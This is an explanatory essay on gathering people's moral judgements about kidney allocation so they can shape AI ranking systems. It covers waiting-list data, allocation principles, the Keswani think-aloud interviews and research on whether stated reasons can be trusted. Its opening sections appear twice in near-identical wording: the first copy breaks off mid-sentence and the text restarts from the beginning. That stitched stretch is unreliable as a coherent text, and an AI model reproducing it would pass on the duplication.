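# Eliciting Human Moral Judgements About Scarce-Resource Allocation for the Design of AI Systems

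## Why ask people how scarce resources should be allocated before building an AI?

When there are fewer kidneys, hearts or hospital beds than people who need them, someone has to decide who goes first. Software now does part of that work, and it needs instructions about what should count when ranking patients, such as years of waiting, the chance of surviving the operation, or perhaps having small children at home. One way to get those instructions is to show patients, doctors or members of the public a series of cases, record who they think should come first, and build a model from the answers. Researchers in computer science, psychology and ethics call a planned procedure of this kind elicitation. They hope to collect moral judgements, meaning people's views of what should be done, as opposed to what they would like or what they predict. Stakeholders are the people the system affects or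 who are responsible for it, including patients, donors, clinicians and the public.

### The kidney shortage

Much of this research concerns kidneys. On 3 April 2026, 97,059 people were on the US waiting list for a kidney, according to the American Kidney Fund's *Kidney failure United States* (2026), citing the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the list. The kidney chapter of the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Lentine, Smith and colleagues, gives 143,982 adults for 2024, but that total includes everyone on the list at any point in the year and counts patients registered at two hospitals twice.

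The list does not shrink, because more people join it than receive a kidney. In the overview of the same *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Hart, Schladt and Snyder count 50,481 additions in 2024 against 28,492 transplants. Of the adults who joined between 2019 and 2021, about 45 per cent had received a kidney three years later and 28 per cent were still waiting. Nearly 7 per cent had died on the list, and the remaining fifth had left it for other reasons, such as becoming too ill for surgery. More donors would help, but supply is only part of the problem, because about 29 per cent of the kidneys recovered from dead donors in 2024 went unused. Among the kidneys rated worst on the official donor index, the share was almost 70 per cent.

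Most people whose kidneys have failed stay alive through dialysis, which cleans the blood in place of the kidneys. It commonly takes several hours on a machine, three times a week. There are 557,869 Americans on dialysis, and according to the American Kidney Fund, more than 80 per cent of them cannot work. A transplant frees the patient from dialysis and offers the best chance of long survival, but it requires major surgery and drugs to keep the immune system from attacking the new kidney. The kidney also may not last. Among people aged 65 or over who received a kidney from a dead donor in 2017–2019, about a third had lost the kidney or died within five years.

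### The waiting list and kidney exchange

A kidney can come from someone who has died or from a living donor, since a person needs only one kidney. Different systems handle the two kinds of donation.

In the US, organs from dead donors are allocated through a national waiting list. HHS OIG's *Psychosocial Characteristics and Their Association With Kidney Transplant Programs Waitlist Rates* explains that each hospital's transplant programme decides which patients are suitable to join the list. GAO's *Organ Transplantation* (2026) describes what happens next. When a donor dies, a local non-profit enters the donor's blood type, location and other details into a national computer system. The system finds the medically compatible patients and ranks them by rules specific to that organ. The hospital of the top-ranked patient gets the first offer and has about an hour to respond. If it refuses,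 the next hospital has thirty minutes, and so on down the list. For kidneys, the rank depends mainly on how long the patient's own kidneys have been failing. Each adult also has a score that estimates how long they would survive after a transplant.

Kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing but incompatible living donor. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes the simplest case, in which a husband wants to give his wife a kidney and a sister wants to give one to her brother, but neither donor's blood type is compatible with the intended recipient's. If the husband's kidney suits the brother and the sister's suits the wife, the two pairs can swap. With hundreds of pairs there are many more possible swaps, and software searches for a good combination. Exchanges supplied 23.4 per cent of US living-donor transplants in 2024, or roughly 1,500 operations.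 Whereas a waiting list is used to find the next patient for a single kidney, an exchange involves choosing the best set of swaps from a pool of pairs. Two sets can yield the same number of transplants for different patients, in which case the software needs another criterion for choosing between them.

### Why a medical rule is also a moral one

Consider two invented patients who both match a kidney from a dead donor. Anna is 30, started dialysis two years ago and joined the waiting list the same week. Ben is 67 and started dialysis seven years ago, but his doctor referred him late and he joined the list only last year. Who should get the kidney depends on the rule:

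| Rule | First in line |
| --- | --- |
| Longest time since dialysis began | Ben |
| Longest time on the waiting list | Anna |
| Best chance of being alive five years after the transplant | Anna |
| Greatest risk of dying while waiting | Ben |
| Lottery | Either |

The table is based on real survival figures. Of the adults who received a kidney from a deceased donor in 2017–2019, 95.5 per cent of those aged 18 to 34 were alive five years later, against 69.8 per cent of those aged 65 or over. The youngest adults also have the lowest death rate while they wait, so the person who would do best with the kidney is often not the person in most danger without it. A hospital could fill in the first four rows from its records without discussing ethics. But a programmer can't tell from those records which row to use, and choosing "the medical one" doesn't settle it, because all four are medical.

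The first two rows differ only in when the clock starts. US policy starts it when the kidneys fail, so time on dialysis before listing counts, which protects people like Ben whose doctors were slow. How hospitals measure kidney function can matter just as much as when the clock starts. They used to estimate it with a formula that took account of race and gave a higher figure for Black patients than for others with the same blood test result, so some Black patients qualified for the list later than they otherwise would have. In January 2023 the OPTN began to credit those patients with the waiting time they had lost. In 2024 Black candidates had the highest rate of deceased-donor transplants of any racial group, which Lentine and colleagues link to the change.

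In *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (2009), the philosophers Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel sorted the main principles behind such rules into four families. A rule can aim for the most benefit, by saving the most lives or the most years of life. It can favour those in greatest need, such as the sickest. It can treat everyone equally, for instance through a lottery. Or it can reward usefulness to society, as when nurses get a vaccine first. Waiting time counts as equal treatment because a queue is supposed to ignore who people are, but the three philosophers objected that in practice it favours people with the money and knowledge to join early. They thought no single principle was enough. Real systems also combine principles, which requires deciding how much weight to give each.

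### Writing principles down or learning from judgements

Traditionally, experts put values into software by agreeing on principles and turning them into rules, which a computer applies to each patient. The rules are open to inspection and the same for everybody, which is a large advantage.

The difficulty comes when principles conflict. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four well-known principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. Any of them can override another. In the case above, beneficence seems to favour Anna, and justice arguably favours Ben, who has endured dialysis for longer. The four principles don't give a computer a way to calculate how many extra years of dialysis outweigh a difference of 26 percentage points in five-year survival. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think it is a worse problem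 that somebody must first choose the principles, and moral theorists have not agreed on them.

The alternative is to begin with judgements about cases and let a computer find the pattern. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg sketch a pure version. Perhaps a thousand people each describe a hundred moral problems in their own words and mark which action is wrong, then judge a hundred problems that others wrote. A neural network learns from 90 per cent of this material, and the researchers check its predictions on the rest. They raise two objections to their own sketch. It needs an enormous amount of data, because the network starts with no idea which words matter. And it can predict a verdict without giving any reason for it. The first objection has lost much of its force since 2021, because large language models start with a good command of ordinary language. The second still seems right to me-

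## Why ask people how scarce resources should be allocated before building an AI?

When there are fewer kidneys, hearts or hospital beds than people who need them, someone has to decide who goes first. Software now does part of that work, and software that ranks patients needs instructions about what should count, such as years of waiting, the chance of surviving the operation, or perhaps having small children at home. One way to get those instructions is to ask people. Researchers in computer science, psychology and ethics show patients, doctors or members of the public a series of cases, record who they think should come first, and build a model from the answers. They call a planned procedure of this kind elicitation. They hope to collect moral judgements, meaning people's views of what should be done, rather than what they would like or predict. Stakeholders are all those whom the system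 affects or who are responsible for it, including patients, donors, clinicians and the public.

### The kidney shortage

Much of this research concerns kidneys. On 3 April 2026, 97,059 people were on the US waiting list for a kidney, according to the American Kidney Fund's *Kidney failure United States* (2026), citing the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the list. Lentine, Smith and colleagues, in the kidney chapter of the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, give a larger figure of 143,982 adults for 2024, but that total includes everyone who was on the list at any point in the year and counts a patient who registers at two hospitals twice.

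Far more people join the list than receive a kidney. In their overview of the same *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Hart, Schladt and Snyder count 50,481 additions and 28,492 transplants in 2024. Three years after joining the list, about 45 per cent of adults who joined between 2019 and 2021 had received a kidney, 28 per cent were still waiting and nearly 7 per cent had died. The remaining fifth had left the list for other reasons, such as becoming too ill for surgery. More donors would help, but supply is only part of the problem. In 2024, about 29 per cent of the kidneys recovered from dead donors went unused, including almost 70 per cent of those rated worst by the official donor index.

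Most people whose kidneys have failed stay alive through dialysis, which cleans the blood in place of the kidneys and commonly takes several hours on a machine, three times a week. About 558,000 Americans are on dialysis, and according to the American Kidney Fund, more than 80 per cent of them cannot work. A transplant frees the patient from dialysis and offers the best chance of living long, but it requires major surgery and drugs to keep the immune system from attacking the new organ, which may still fail. Among people aged 65 or over who received a kidney from a dead donor in 2017–2019, about a third had lost the kidney or died within five years.

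### The waiting list and kidney exchange

A kidney can come from someone who has died or from a living donor, since a person needs only one of the two.

Organs from dead donors go to patients on a national waiting list. Patients can join it only if a hospital's transplant programme decides they are suitable, according to *Psychosocial Characteristics and Their Association With Kidney Transplant Programs Waitlist Rates*, a report by the US health department's inspectors (HHS OIG). GAO's *Organ Transplantation* (2026) describes what happens next. When a donor becomes available, a local non-profit organisation enters the donor's blood type, location and other details into a national computer system, which finds the medically compatible patients and ranks them by rules specific to that organ. The hospital of the top-ranked patient gets the first offer and has about an hour to respond. If it refuses,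 the next hospital has thirty minutes, and so on down the list. For kidneys, the rank depends mainly on how long the patient's own kidneys have been failing, and each adult also has a score estimating survival after a transplant.

Kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing but incompatible living donor. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes the simplest case, in which a husband wants to give his wife a kidney but their blood types are incompatible, and a sister has the same problem with her brother. If the husband's kidney suits the brother and the sister's suits the wife, the two pairs can swap and both patients receive a kidney. Larger pools allow many more possible swaps, and software searches for a good combination. Exchanges supplied 23.4 per cent of US living-donor transplants in 2024, or roughly 1,500 operations. Whereas the waiting list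 is used to find the next patient for a single kidney, an exchange involves choosing the best set of swaps from a pool of pairs. Two sets can yield the same number of transplants for different patients, and the software then needs a further criterion for choosing between them.

### Why a medical rule is also a moral one

Consider two invented patients who both match a kidney from a dead donor. Anna is 30, started dialysis two years ago and joined the waiting list the same week. Ben is 67 and started dialysis seven years ago, but his doctor referred him late and he joined the list only last year. Who should get the kidney depends on the rule:

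| Rule | First in line |
| --- | --- |
| Longest time since dialysis began | Ben |
| Longest time on the waiting list | Anna |
| Best chance of being alive five years after the transplant | Anna |
| Greatest risk of dying while waiting | Ben |
| Lottery | Either |

Real data support the survival pattern in the table. Of the adults who received a dead donor's kidney in 2017–2019, 95.5 per cent of those aged 18 to 34 were alive five years later, compared with 69.8 per cent of those aged 65 or over. The youngest adults also have the lowest death rate while they wait, so the person who would do best with the kidney may well not be the person in most danger without it. A hospital could fill in the first four rows from its records without discussing ethics, but those records can't determine which row to use. A programmer who wants a medical criterion would still have to choose among those four.

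The first two rows differ only in when waiting time starts. US policy counts time on dialysis before listing, which protects people like Ben whose doctors were slow to get them listed. How kidney function is measured can matter just as much as when waiting time starts. Hospitals used to estimate it with a formula that included race and gave Black patients a higher figure than others with the same blood test result, so some Black patients started accruing waiting time later than they otherwise would have. In January 2023 the OPTN began crediting those patients with the time they had lost. In 2024 Black candidates had the highest rate of deceased-donor transplants of any racial group, which Lentine and colleagues link to the change.

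*Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) sorts the main ideas behind such rules into four families. A rule can aim for the most benefit, by saving the most lives or the most years of life. It can favour those in greatest need, such as the sickest. It can treat everyone equally, for instance through a lottery. Waiting time belongs in this family because a queue is supposed to ignore who people are, though Persad and his colleagues objected that in practice it favours those with the means to join early. Finally, a rule can reward usefulness to society, as when nurses get a vaccine first. They thought that no single principle was enough. Real systems also combine principles, so their designers have to decide how much weight to give each one.

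### Writing principles down or learning from judgements

Traditionally, experts build values into an allocation system by agreeing on principles and turning them into rules, which a computer applies to each patient. A large advantage is that anyone can inspect the rules, and they are the same for everybody.

Principles are hard to apply when they conflict. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four for medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. Any of them can override another. In the case above, beneficence seems to favour Anna, and justice arguably favours Ben, who has endured dialysis for longer. A computer cannot work out from these principles how many extra years of dialysis outweigh a difference of 26 percentage points in five-year survival. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg see a worse problem, which is that somebody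 must first choose the principles, and moral theorists do not agree on them.

The alternative is to begin with judgements about cases and let a computer find the pattern. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg sketch a pure version in which perhaps a thousand people each describe a hundred moral problems in their own words, mark which option is wrong, and then judge a hundred problems that others wrote. A neural network learns from 90 per cent of this material, and the researchers check its predictions on the rest. The two philosophers object that the network needs an enormous amount of data, because it starts with no information about which words matter, and that it can predict a verdict without giving any reason for it. The first objection is much weaker than it was in 2021, because large language models start with a good command of ordinary language. The second still holds, because a patient denied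 a kidney that goes to someone else deserves a better explanation than that most people would have made the same choice.

Their proposal combines the two approaches. Researchers first survey people to find out which features of a patient they consider morally relevant, such as years on the waiting list. They then describe cases using those features, collect people's judgements, and train a model on them to learn how people decide. Because people recognise these features, the model is more likely to yield reasons. But it can only learn about features on the list. If the case descriptions leave out whether a patient has children, the model can't learn whether that matters to people.

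Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also doubt that the people who decide now do so under good conditions. A transplant surgeon told them of being woken at 3 a.m. to choose which of his patients would get a dead donor's kidney. He had a few minutes, no time to read the charts, and presumably some patients he liked more than others. Hospital ethics committees do better, but they often meet briefly, defer to some members over others, and may not share the values of the community around them. The public pays for public hospitals, and a hospital that ignores its values risks losing its support. None of this requires the public to be wiser than the surgeon. (Whether patients, experts or the public should have the most say is a separate argument.)

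### From answers to a working system

Researchers have tried this approach on self-driving cars, food donations and antibiotics as well as organs. The work usually has five steps.

1. **Choose whom to ask.** Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, for example, interviewed twenty members of the US public about kidneys. Others have gone to patients or kidney specialists.
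2. **Ask them.** The usual question is a pairwise comparison, which shows two options, such as Anna and Ben, and asks which should be chosen.
3. **Model the answers.** The researchers look for a formula that reproduces a person's choices and predicts the choices that person would make in new cases. Typically it gives each feature a weight, a number for how much that feature counts.
4. **Combine them.** People disagree, and a kidney can go to only one patient. Aggregation turns many people's judgements into one ranking, set of weights or policy.
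5. **Put the result to use.** The combined model might rank patients by itself, or break ties in an exchange. It might also serve as decision support, which means that it advises a human who takes the final decision.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) went through almost the whole sequence for heart transplants in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked participants to compare overall results of an allocation policy, where better survival after transplants might come with more deaths on the waiting list, longer distances or less equal access. Each person answered about forty questions. The researchers fitted weights to the answers, combined them, and had a computer search for the policy that scored best. The OPTN has not adopted that policy, so it has only been simulated.

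Each step relies on the one before, so a model fitted to careless answers will reproduce that carelessness, however precise the model is. Keswani and colleagues also point out that the standard methods assume people have stable, well-defined preferences.

### What people think and what is right

Suppose a perfect survey found that 80 per cent of Americans would give lower priority to a patient with a violent criminal record than to one without. Getting from this fact about Americans to a rule that hospitals ought to follow would require a further moral premise that the survey cannot provide, for instance that a public system should defer to the majority on this kind of question.

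The example is realistic. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite surveys in which many respondents wanted transplant centres to consider violent crime, the number of dependents, and whether misbehaviour had caused the kidney disease. They report that most kidney exchanges consider medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and waiting time. The public may have noticed something that the hospitals overlooked, or it may want to punish sick people. A larger sample would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not resolve it.

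Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that the public can be wrong, because people forget relevant facts, get confused when there are many, judge in anger, and favour their own. They propose estimating what people would think without these faults. The idea comes partly from the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. It also comes from a philosophical tradition which holds that wrong acts are those an informed, rational and impartial observer would disapprove of. On this view, the AI should use survey answers to predict people's corrected judgements.

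This only partly closes the gap. Correcting for ignorance is fairly safe, since hardly anyone would defend basing a judgement on a factual mistake. Correcting for emotion and bias is harder. Someone who would send a heavy drinker to the back of the queue may be expressing disgust or a considered view about responsibility, and whoever programs the correction has to decide which. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that they impose no outside standard, because people already criticise one another for being emotional or biased. But people often disagree about when that criticism is fair.

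## How is a think-aloud interview on kidney allocation run, and can its reports be trusted?

A survey answer rarely shows whether it came from disgust or a considered view. One way to find out is a think-aloud procedure, in which people say what passes through their minds as they decide. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer has a fixed list of topics but can follow up on answers. Keswani and colleagues used both methods when they interviewed twenty Americans about kidney allocation. They also published their script, so readers can examine what each step was for and how it may have distorted the answers.

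### Recruitment and briefing

Keswani and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research, and interviewed them online between January and July 2024. They paid each person at least $20, plus a bonus if the interview ran past 45 minutes, and recorded only audio. They wanted lay people because earlier studies had covered kidney specialists and patients. People could take part with or without experience of kidney disease. The researchers asked beforehand whether participants or anyone close to them had been through a transplant and, if so, whether they were still willing to discuss the subject.

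Recruiting online is quick, but Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that it favours people who are comfortable with technology. The twenty participants were also mostly women and leaned liberal.

At the start of each interview, the interviewer said that the answers would help determine whether and how an AI might assist professionals with such decisions. Participants deserve to know this before they talk, but it may have changed what they said. People who expect a computer to use their answers have a reason to offer tidy rules and leave out any confusion or inconsistency. That could bias the results, because the study was meant to find out whether ordinary moral thinking is tidy enough for a computer to model. The interview ended with questions about AI, and participants may have answered differently because the interviewer's team might build one. Keswani and colleagues had no comparison group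 that heard about the AI only at the end, so the size of either effect is unknown.

The interviewer then briefly described the shortage of kidneys and the burdens of dialysis, and said that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. This gave everyone the same basic facts and made clear that the choices were about life and death. At least four participants later treated waiting time as important only when it fell within that five-to-ten-year range. That is a sensible use of evidence, but the cutoff came from the interviewer. The average also hides large differences between a patient of 30 and one of 67, and with survival figures by age the same people might have drawn the line elsewhere or not at all. If a researcher programmed their cutoff into a model as a moral value, the model would partly reflect the briefing.

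The interviewer then asked participants to imagine that a hospital was writing new rules for allocating kidneys and had put them on the committee as members of the community. No existing rule bound them, and they could propose whatever system they thought best, for whatever reasons. This discourages people from guessing what the law says or what doctors do, and so helps to elicit moral judgements rather than predictions. It also requires them both to choose between particular patients and to recommend a policy for future ones. These tasks can lead to different answers, since a participant might give this kidney to a mother of two and still not want hospitals to ask patients about their children. The script never separates the two tasks, which caused trouble later in the interview.

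### From open questions to hard cases

The interviewer began the questions about patients by asking which features should count when deciding who gets priority, which should not, and why. Age came up in almost every interview at this point. Because the interviewer had not yet suggested any features, those that participants raised were probably ones they already thought important.

The interviewer then went through a list of nine features and asked about any that the participant had not mentioned:

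- age
- years of life that the patient would gain from the transplant
- number of dependents, such as young children or elderly parents
- past behaviour, such as drinking or smoking, that might have caused the kidney disease
- criminal record
- obesity
- years on the waiting list
- other illnesses, such as skin cancer
- hours per week that the patient could work after a successful transplant

The list reminded people of features they might have forgotten, and ensured that all twenty gave a view on the same ones. But asking about criminal records also suggests that a reasonable person might take them into account. Agreement after a prompt is therefore weaker evidence than an unprompted mention, and an analysis that counts both as "considers the feature relevant" loses that distinction.

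Participants then had to choose between patients. For the first comparison, the interviewer picked two features that the participant had called relevant and entered them into a computer program, which produced two patients who were alike in everything else, with one feature favouring each. Someone who cared about dependents and waiting time might see a patient with three dependents and one year on the list next to a patient with no dependents and seven years on the list. Participants therefore had to weigh two things they cared about, without too much other detail to consider. But because different participants faced different dilemmas, the researchers could not compare their choices.

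Two further pairs were the same for everybody. Each patient had six features: expected years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours, years waiting and past serious crimes. Keswani and colleagues took both pairs from an earlier survey in which many people had found them difficult and had changed their answers on seeing them again. Interview participants were divided too, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in one pair and 12 in the other. Hard cases are useful here because people settle easy ones before they have said much. But a study that uses only hard cases reveals little about how often people would hesitate over an ordinary pair. Everyone also saw the same patient as A, so the study could not detect any tendency to favour whichever patient comes first.

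For the opening comparison, the interviewer asked participants to think out loud and "share whatever is going on in your head", even if they were not yet sure of their answer. For the two fixed pairs, the interviewer asked them to think out loud about their reasoning and share how they were making the decision. This small change in wording matters a good deal for how far the answers can be trusted.

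After participants had made their choices, the interviewer showed them five strategies on the screen and asked how well each described their own process, on a scale from "not at all" to "perfectly". The strategies were going with one's gut, choosing the option one would regret least, choosing the option that gave the most satisfaction or pride, stringing together if-then statements with cutoffs, and giving each feature a weight and adding or comparing the weights. The last two correspond to decision trees and linear models, which computer scientists already use, so it would be convenient if participants recognised their own process in them. But participants had by then spent most of the interview giving reasons, and it would be awkward to admit that they had decided a matter of life and death by gut feeling. A high rating for weights may partly reflect that awkwardness.

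The closing questions were whether an AI would be helpful for such decisions, whether anything had surprised the participant, and whether they had any feedback. Asking about surprises takes little time and can reveal what the script has missed.

### From transcripts to findings

Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers corrected the errors. They then used reflexive thematic analysis, a method that the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed. A researcher reads the transcripts closely and attaches short labels, called codes, to passages. Semantic codes describe what the person said, and latent codes interpret it. If a participant says that a younger patient has more life ahead, a semantic code might be "younger patients gain more years", and a latent code might be "uses age as a stand-in for benefit". The researchers then look for patterns among the codes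 and develop them into themes.

Many research teams instead write a codebook, a list of codes with definitions. Two coders apply it separately and calculate how often they agree. In reflexive analysis, researchers expect two readers to notice different things, and they discuss the differences to reach a better interpretation. Two members of the kidney team coded all the transcripts independently and discussed where they differed, and the whole team then developed the themes. The team gives no figure for agreement. Because readers' interests shape what they notice, the team also describes its members' backgrounds, including their work on building ethical AI tools, and says that the latent codes reflected the questions behind the project.

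This method is better for finding things that nobody thought to put in a codebook than for counting them. Keswani and colleagues report, for example, that 10 of the 20 participants used cutoffs or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it, but two other readers might have counted 7 or 13. The sample size adds more uncertainty. Even if the participants had been a random sample of Americans, 10 out of 20 would be consistent with a true share of about 30 to 70 per cent.

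Coding by computer avoids disagreement between readers, but the scores may not measure what they are meant to. For *Modeling Wise Decision Making*, Kaman, Sharma and Banerjee (2025) had 100 people in India think aloud about thirteen moral dilemmas shown in pictures, such as finding a wallet. They scored the 1,300 recordings with lists of phrases, counting "I think" towards reflectiveness and "I might be wrong" towards intellectual humility. A person who says "I think" out of habit will therefore be scored as reflective. The resulting wisdom scores had a correlation of only about 0.2 with established questionnaires.

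Keswani and colleagues judged the richness of the material as it came in and stopped after twenty interviews, when they had enough to assess how people's reasoning differed from the standard computer models. Qualitative researchers often say that they continued until new interviews brought no new themes, which they call saturation. Keswani and colleagues instead followed Braun and Clarke, who have questioned whether that idea suits this kind of analysis. Stopping at twenty is defensible for the study's main purpose, because a single person who ignores the difference between one child and two is enough to show that a model which multiplies the number of children by a fixed weight will misdescribe somebody. Estimating how many such people there are would require a much larger sample and a stopping rule that did not depend on the researchers' own sense of having seen enough.

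Three members of the team, Vijay Keswani, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Jana Schaich Borg, acknowledge funding from Duke University, where they work, and from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Sinnott-Armstrong also co-wrote the 2021 proposal to train AI on people's moral judgements, so the team has a stake in the subject. Their conclusions do not obviously serve that stake, since they found that the usual models fail to capture much of what people do. But this finding is also an argument for funding better models.

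### Reporting a thought and explaining it

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that some of what people say about their own minds is reliable, and that one can work out which reports to trust by asking where the information comes from. Psychologists had distrusted such reports for much of the twentieth century, and Ericsson and Simon thought this distrust was too sweeping.

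In Ericsson and Simon's account, people can say what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time, perhaps four. They distinguished three levels of verbalisation. At the first, people voice thoughts that are already in words. At the second, they put other thoughts, such as mental images, into words. At the third, they do something further with the thought, such as selecting the part the researcher wants or finding a reason for it. The first two levels may slow people down but should not change the course of their thinking. The third brings in thoughts that would not otherwise have occurred.

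*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives the example of mental multiplication. A person working out 24 times 36 might mutter "carry the 2", then "one forty four", then "let's see". A listener would struggle to follow this, which is a good sign, because it means the speaker is attending to the sum and not to the listener. Someone choosing between two invented patients, Anna and Ben, might likewise say, "seven years, God... but sixty-seven... and she's only thirty". If the same person says, "I would choose Ben, because those who have suffered longest have the strongest claim", they may be sincere, but they are explaining themselves to a listener, and preparing that explanation could have changed their decision.

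The kidney interview contains requests of both kinds:

| What the interviewer asks | What the participant has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Share whatever is going on in your head | Voice the current thought |
| Think aloud about your reasoning and how you are deciding | Observe and describe one's own thinking while still choosing |
| Say why a feature should count | Produce a reason, possibly for the first time |
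| Rate how well each strategy describes your process | Sum up several past decisions in somebody else's words |

Only the request in the top row is for thinking aloud as Ericsson and Simon define it. Even then, people tend to start explaining, because that is what they normally do when they talk to someone about a decision. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommend simple warm-up tasks, such as the multiplication above, to get participants used to speaking without explaining, but the kidney script has none.

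Reports of current thoughts have a good record in the laboratory. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, people stated the rule they were using to sort each card before placing it, and they departed from the stated rule on only 11 of 34,408 trials. But an accurate report can still be incomplete. Practised skills leave little in short-term memory to report, and people under heavy mental load tend to fall silent. Van den Broek (2026), in *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes*, adds that the method mainly captures processes people are aware of, and that articulate people may seem to think more only because they say more.

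People may hide some of their thoughts when asked who deserves a kidney, which they have no reason to do when thinking aloud about arithmetic. Ericsson and Simon point out that people suppress many of their thoughts in company, including what they think of others, and an interviewer counts as company too. Almost all twenty participants said without prompting that race, gender and religion should not count. Most of them presumably meant it, but a participant who felt inclined to count one of these traits would have been unlikely to say so to a stranger who was recording the conversation.

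### Does talking change the decision?

Ericsson and two colleagues tested the theory in 2011 with a meta-analysis of 94 studies and nearly 3,500 participants. The studies compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did the same task in silence. Plain thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance; the average correlation was −0.03, where zero means no effect. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups. All the speaking groups tended to take longer.

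This supports the distinction between reporting and explaining, although it comes partly from one of the people who drew that distinction. It offers limited reassurance about kidney interviews, because an average effect of zero can hide effects that cancel out. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when the students added three-digit numbers in their heads, which is not surprising because mental addition puts a heavy load on short-term memory. But it raised accuracy by 20 points when they chose between two gambles, a task on which Ericsson and Simon's theory predicted no effect. It made no significant difference on the other two tasks, or across all four combined.

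The gambles are the closest of the four tasks to a choice between patients because, as with Anna and Ben, each option is better in one respect and worse in another. A student might be given a 32 per cent chance of winning $6.90 and a 54 per cent chance of winning $4.30, and had to pick the one worth more on average. Only six students did each task in each condition, so the figure of 20 points is rough. The gambles also had a correct answer, which the kidney pairs do not. Still, the result suggests that speaking can change how people trade one feature against another. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should check for such effects in each new task instead of relying on the theory.

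The effect of thinking aloud may also depend on age. In *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, Fox and Charness (2009) found that it improved older adults' scores on Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. The oldest participant in the kidney interviews was 53. Many kidney patients are older, so researchers who interview patients can't assume that thinking aloud will affect them in the same way as the participants in these interviews.

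To check whether thinking aloud changes kidney choices, researchers could give the same pairs to a silent group and see whether the same share picks patient A. Keswani and colleagues had no such group. However, four of their twenty participants changed an opinion during the discussion, some while giving their reasons, as one would expect if explaining brings in new thoughts.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the interview is for. A researcher who wants to know how people choose when left to themselves should worry about any question that makes them reason more carefully. A hospital that wants the community's considered view might welcome such questions, and would probably rather hear from a participant after they have noticed a problem with counting dependents than before. Keswani and colleagues want a model to reflect both how people actually process the features and how they deliberate,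 and a single interview can't cleanly capture both. The changed opinions may be the more valuable result, provided nobody presents them as a record of how participants would have decided without the interview.

### Do stated reasons explain the judgement?

Even if talking doesn't change the decision, people may give a false account of how they made it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many experiments in which people misidentified what had influenced them, and were often no more accurate than outsiders who had only heard about the situation. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their behaviour may be applying a general theory of why people do such things, rather than remembering anything. An observer could apply the same theory equally well.

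Ericsson and Simon accepted most of the experiments but disputed the conclusions drawn from them. In one, the researcher told a participant that he had taken more electric shock than average and asked why. The participant could not answer from memory because he had never compared himself with the average while taking the shocks. In other cases, researchers asked their questions too long after the event, or asked how people would have behaved under different conditions. Ericsson and Simon also noted that Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that people know what they are attending to, what they feel, how they evaluate things, what they plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking.

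The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, and together they support a usable rule for interpreting the kidney interviews. A participant who says she is looking at the years on the waiting list is probably right. She may also be right if she says the waiting list made her choose patient A, but that is a claim about cause and effect, which she could have made without remembering anything about the choice.

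Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, illustrated the problem for moral judgements. In his best-known story, quoted in *Stranger than Fiction*, a brother and sister on holiday decide to sleep together once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say that this was wrong. According to *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, each time participants gave a reason, such as the risk of a disabled child, the interviewer replied that the story had ruled it out, until they had no reasons left. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and took it as a sign that intuition produces the judgement and reasoning mostly defends it afterwards.

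Edward Royzman and his colleagues dispute this interpretation, arguing that people who condemn the siblings are applying moral principles. Other critics doubt that participants believe the story is harmless. Someone who thinks the siblings took a foolish risk has a reason to condemn them, even if the interviewer insists that nothing went wrong. However, *Just wrong?* reports dumbfounding across a range of stories in a Chinese sample, an Indian sample and a mixed sample mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. The behaviour is therefore not limited to American students, though these findings don't show what causes it.

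Moral dumbfounding may carry over only in part to kidney allocation. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Haidt's original experiment also included the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must steal to save the life of someone he loves. Haidt expected people to weigh the pros and cons of that case calmly, and expected dumbfounding for incest, cannibalism and other things that people find repellent. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that people rarely discuss taboos, so they learn that such acts are wrong without learning why, whereas they learn the reasons about other acts by arguing openly about them. A choice between Anna and Ben is much more like the Heinz dilemma than like incest. But a heavy drinker or a violent criminal may arouse disgust or anger, and a participant's talk about surgical risk or fairness could then well be a more respectable reason that hides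 this reaction.

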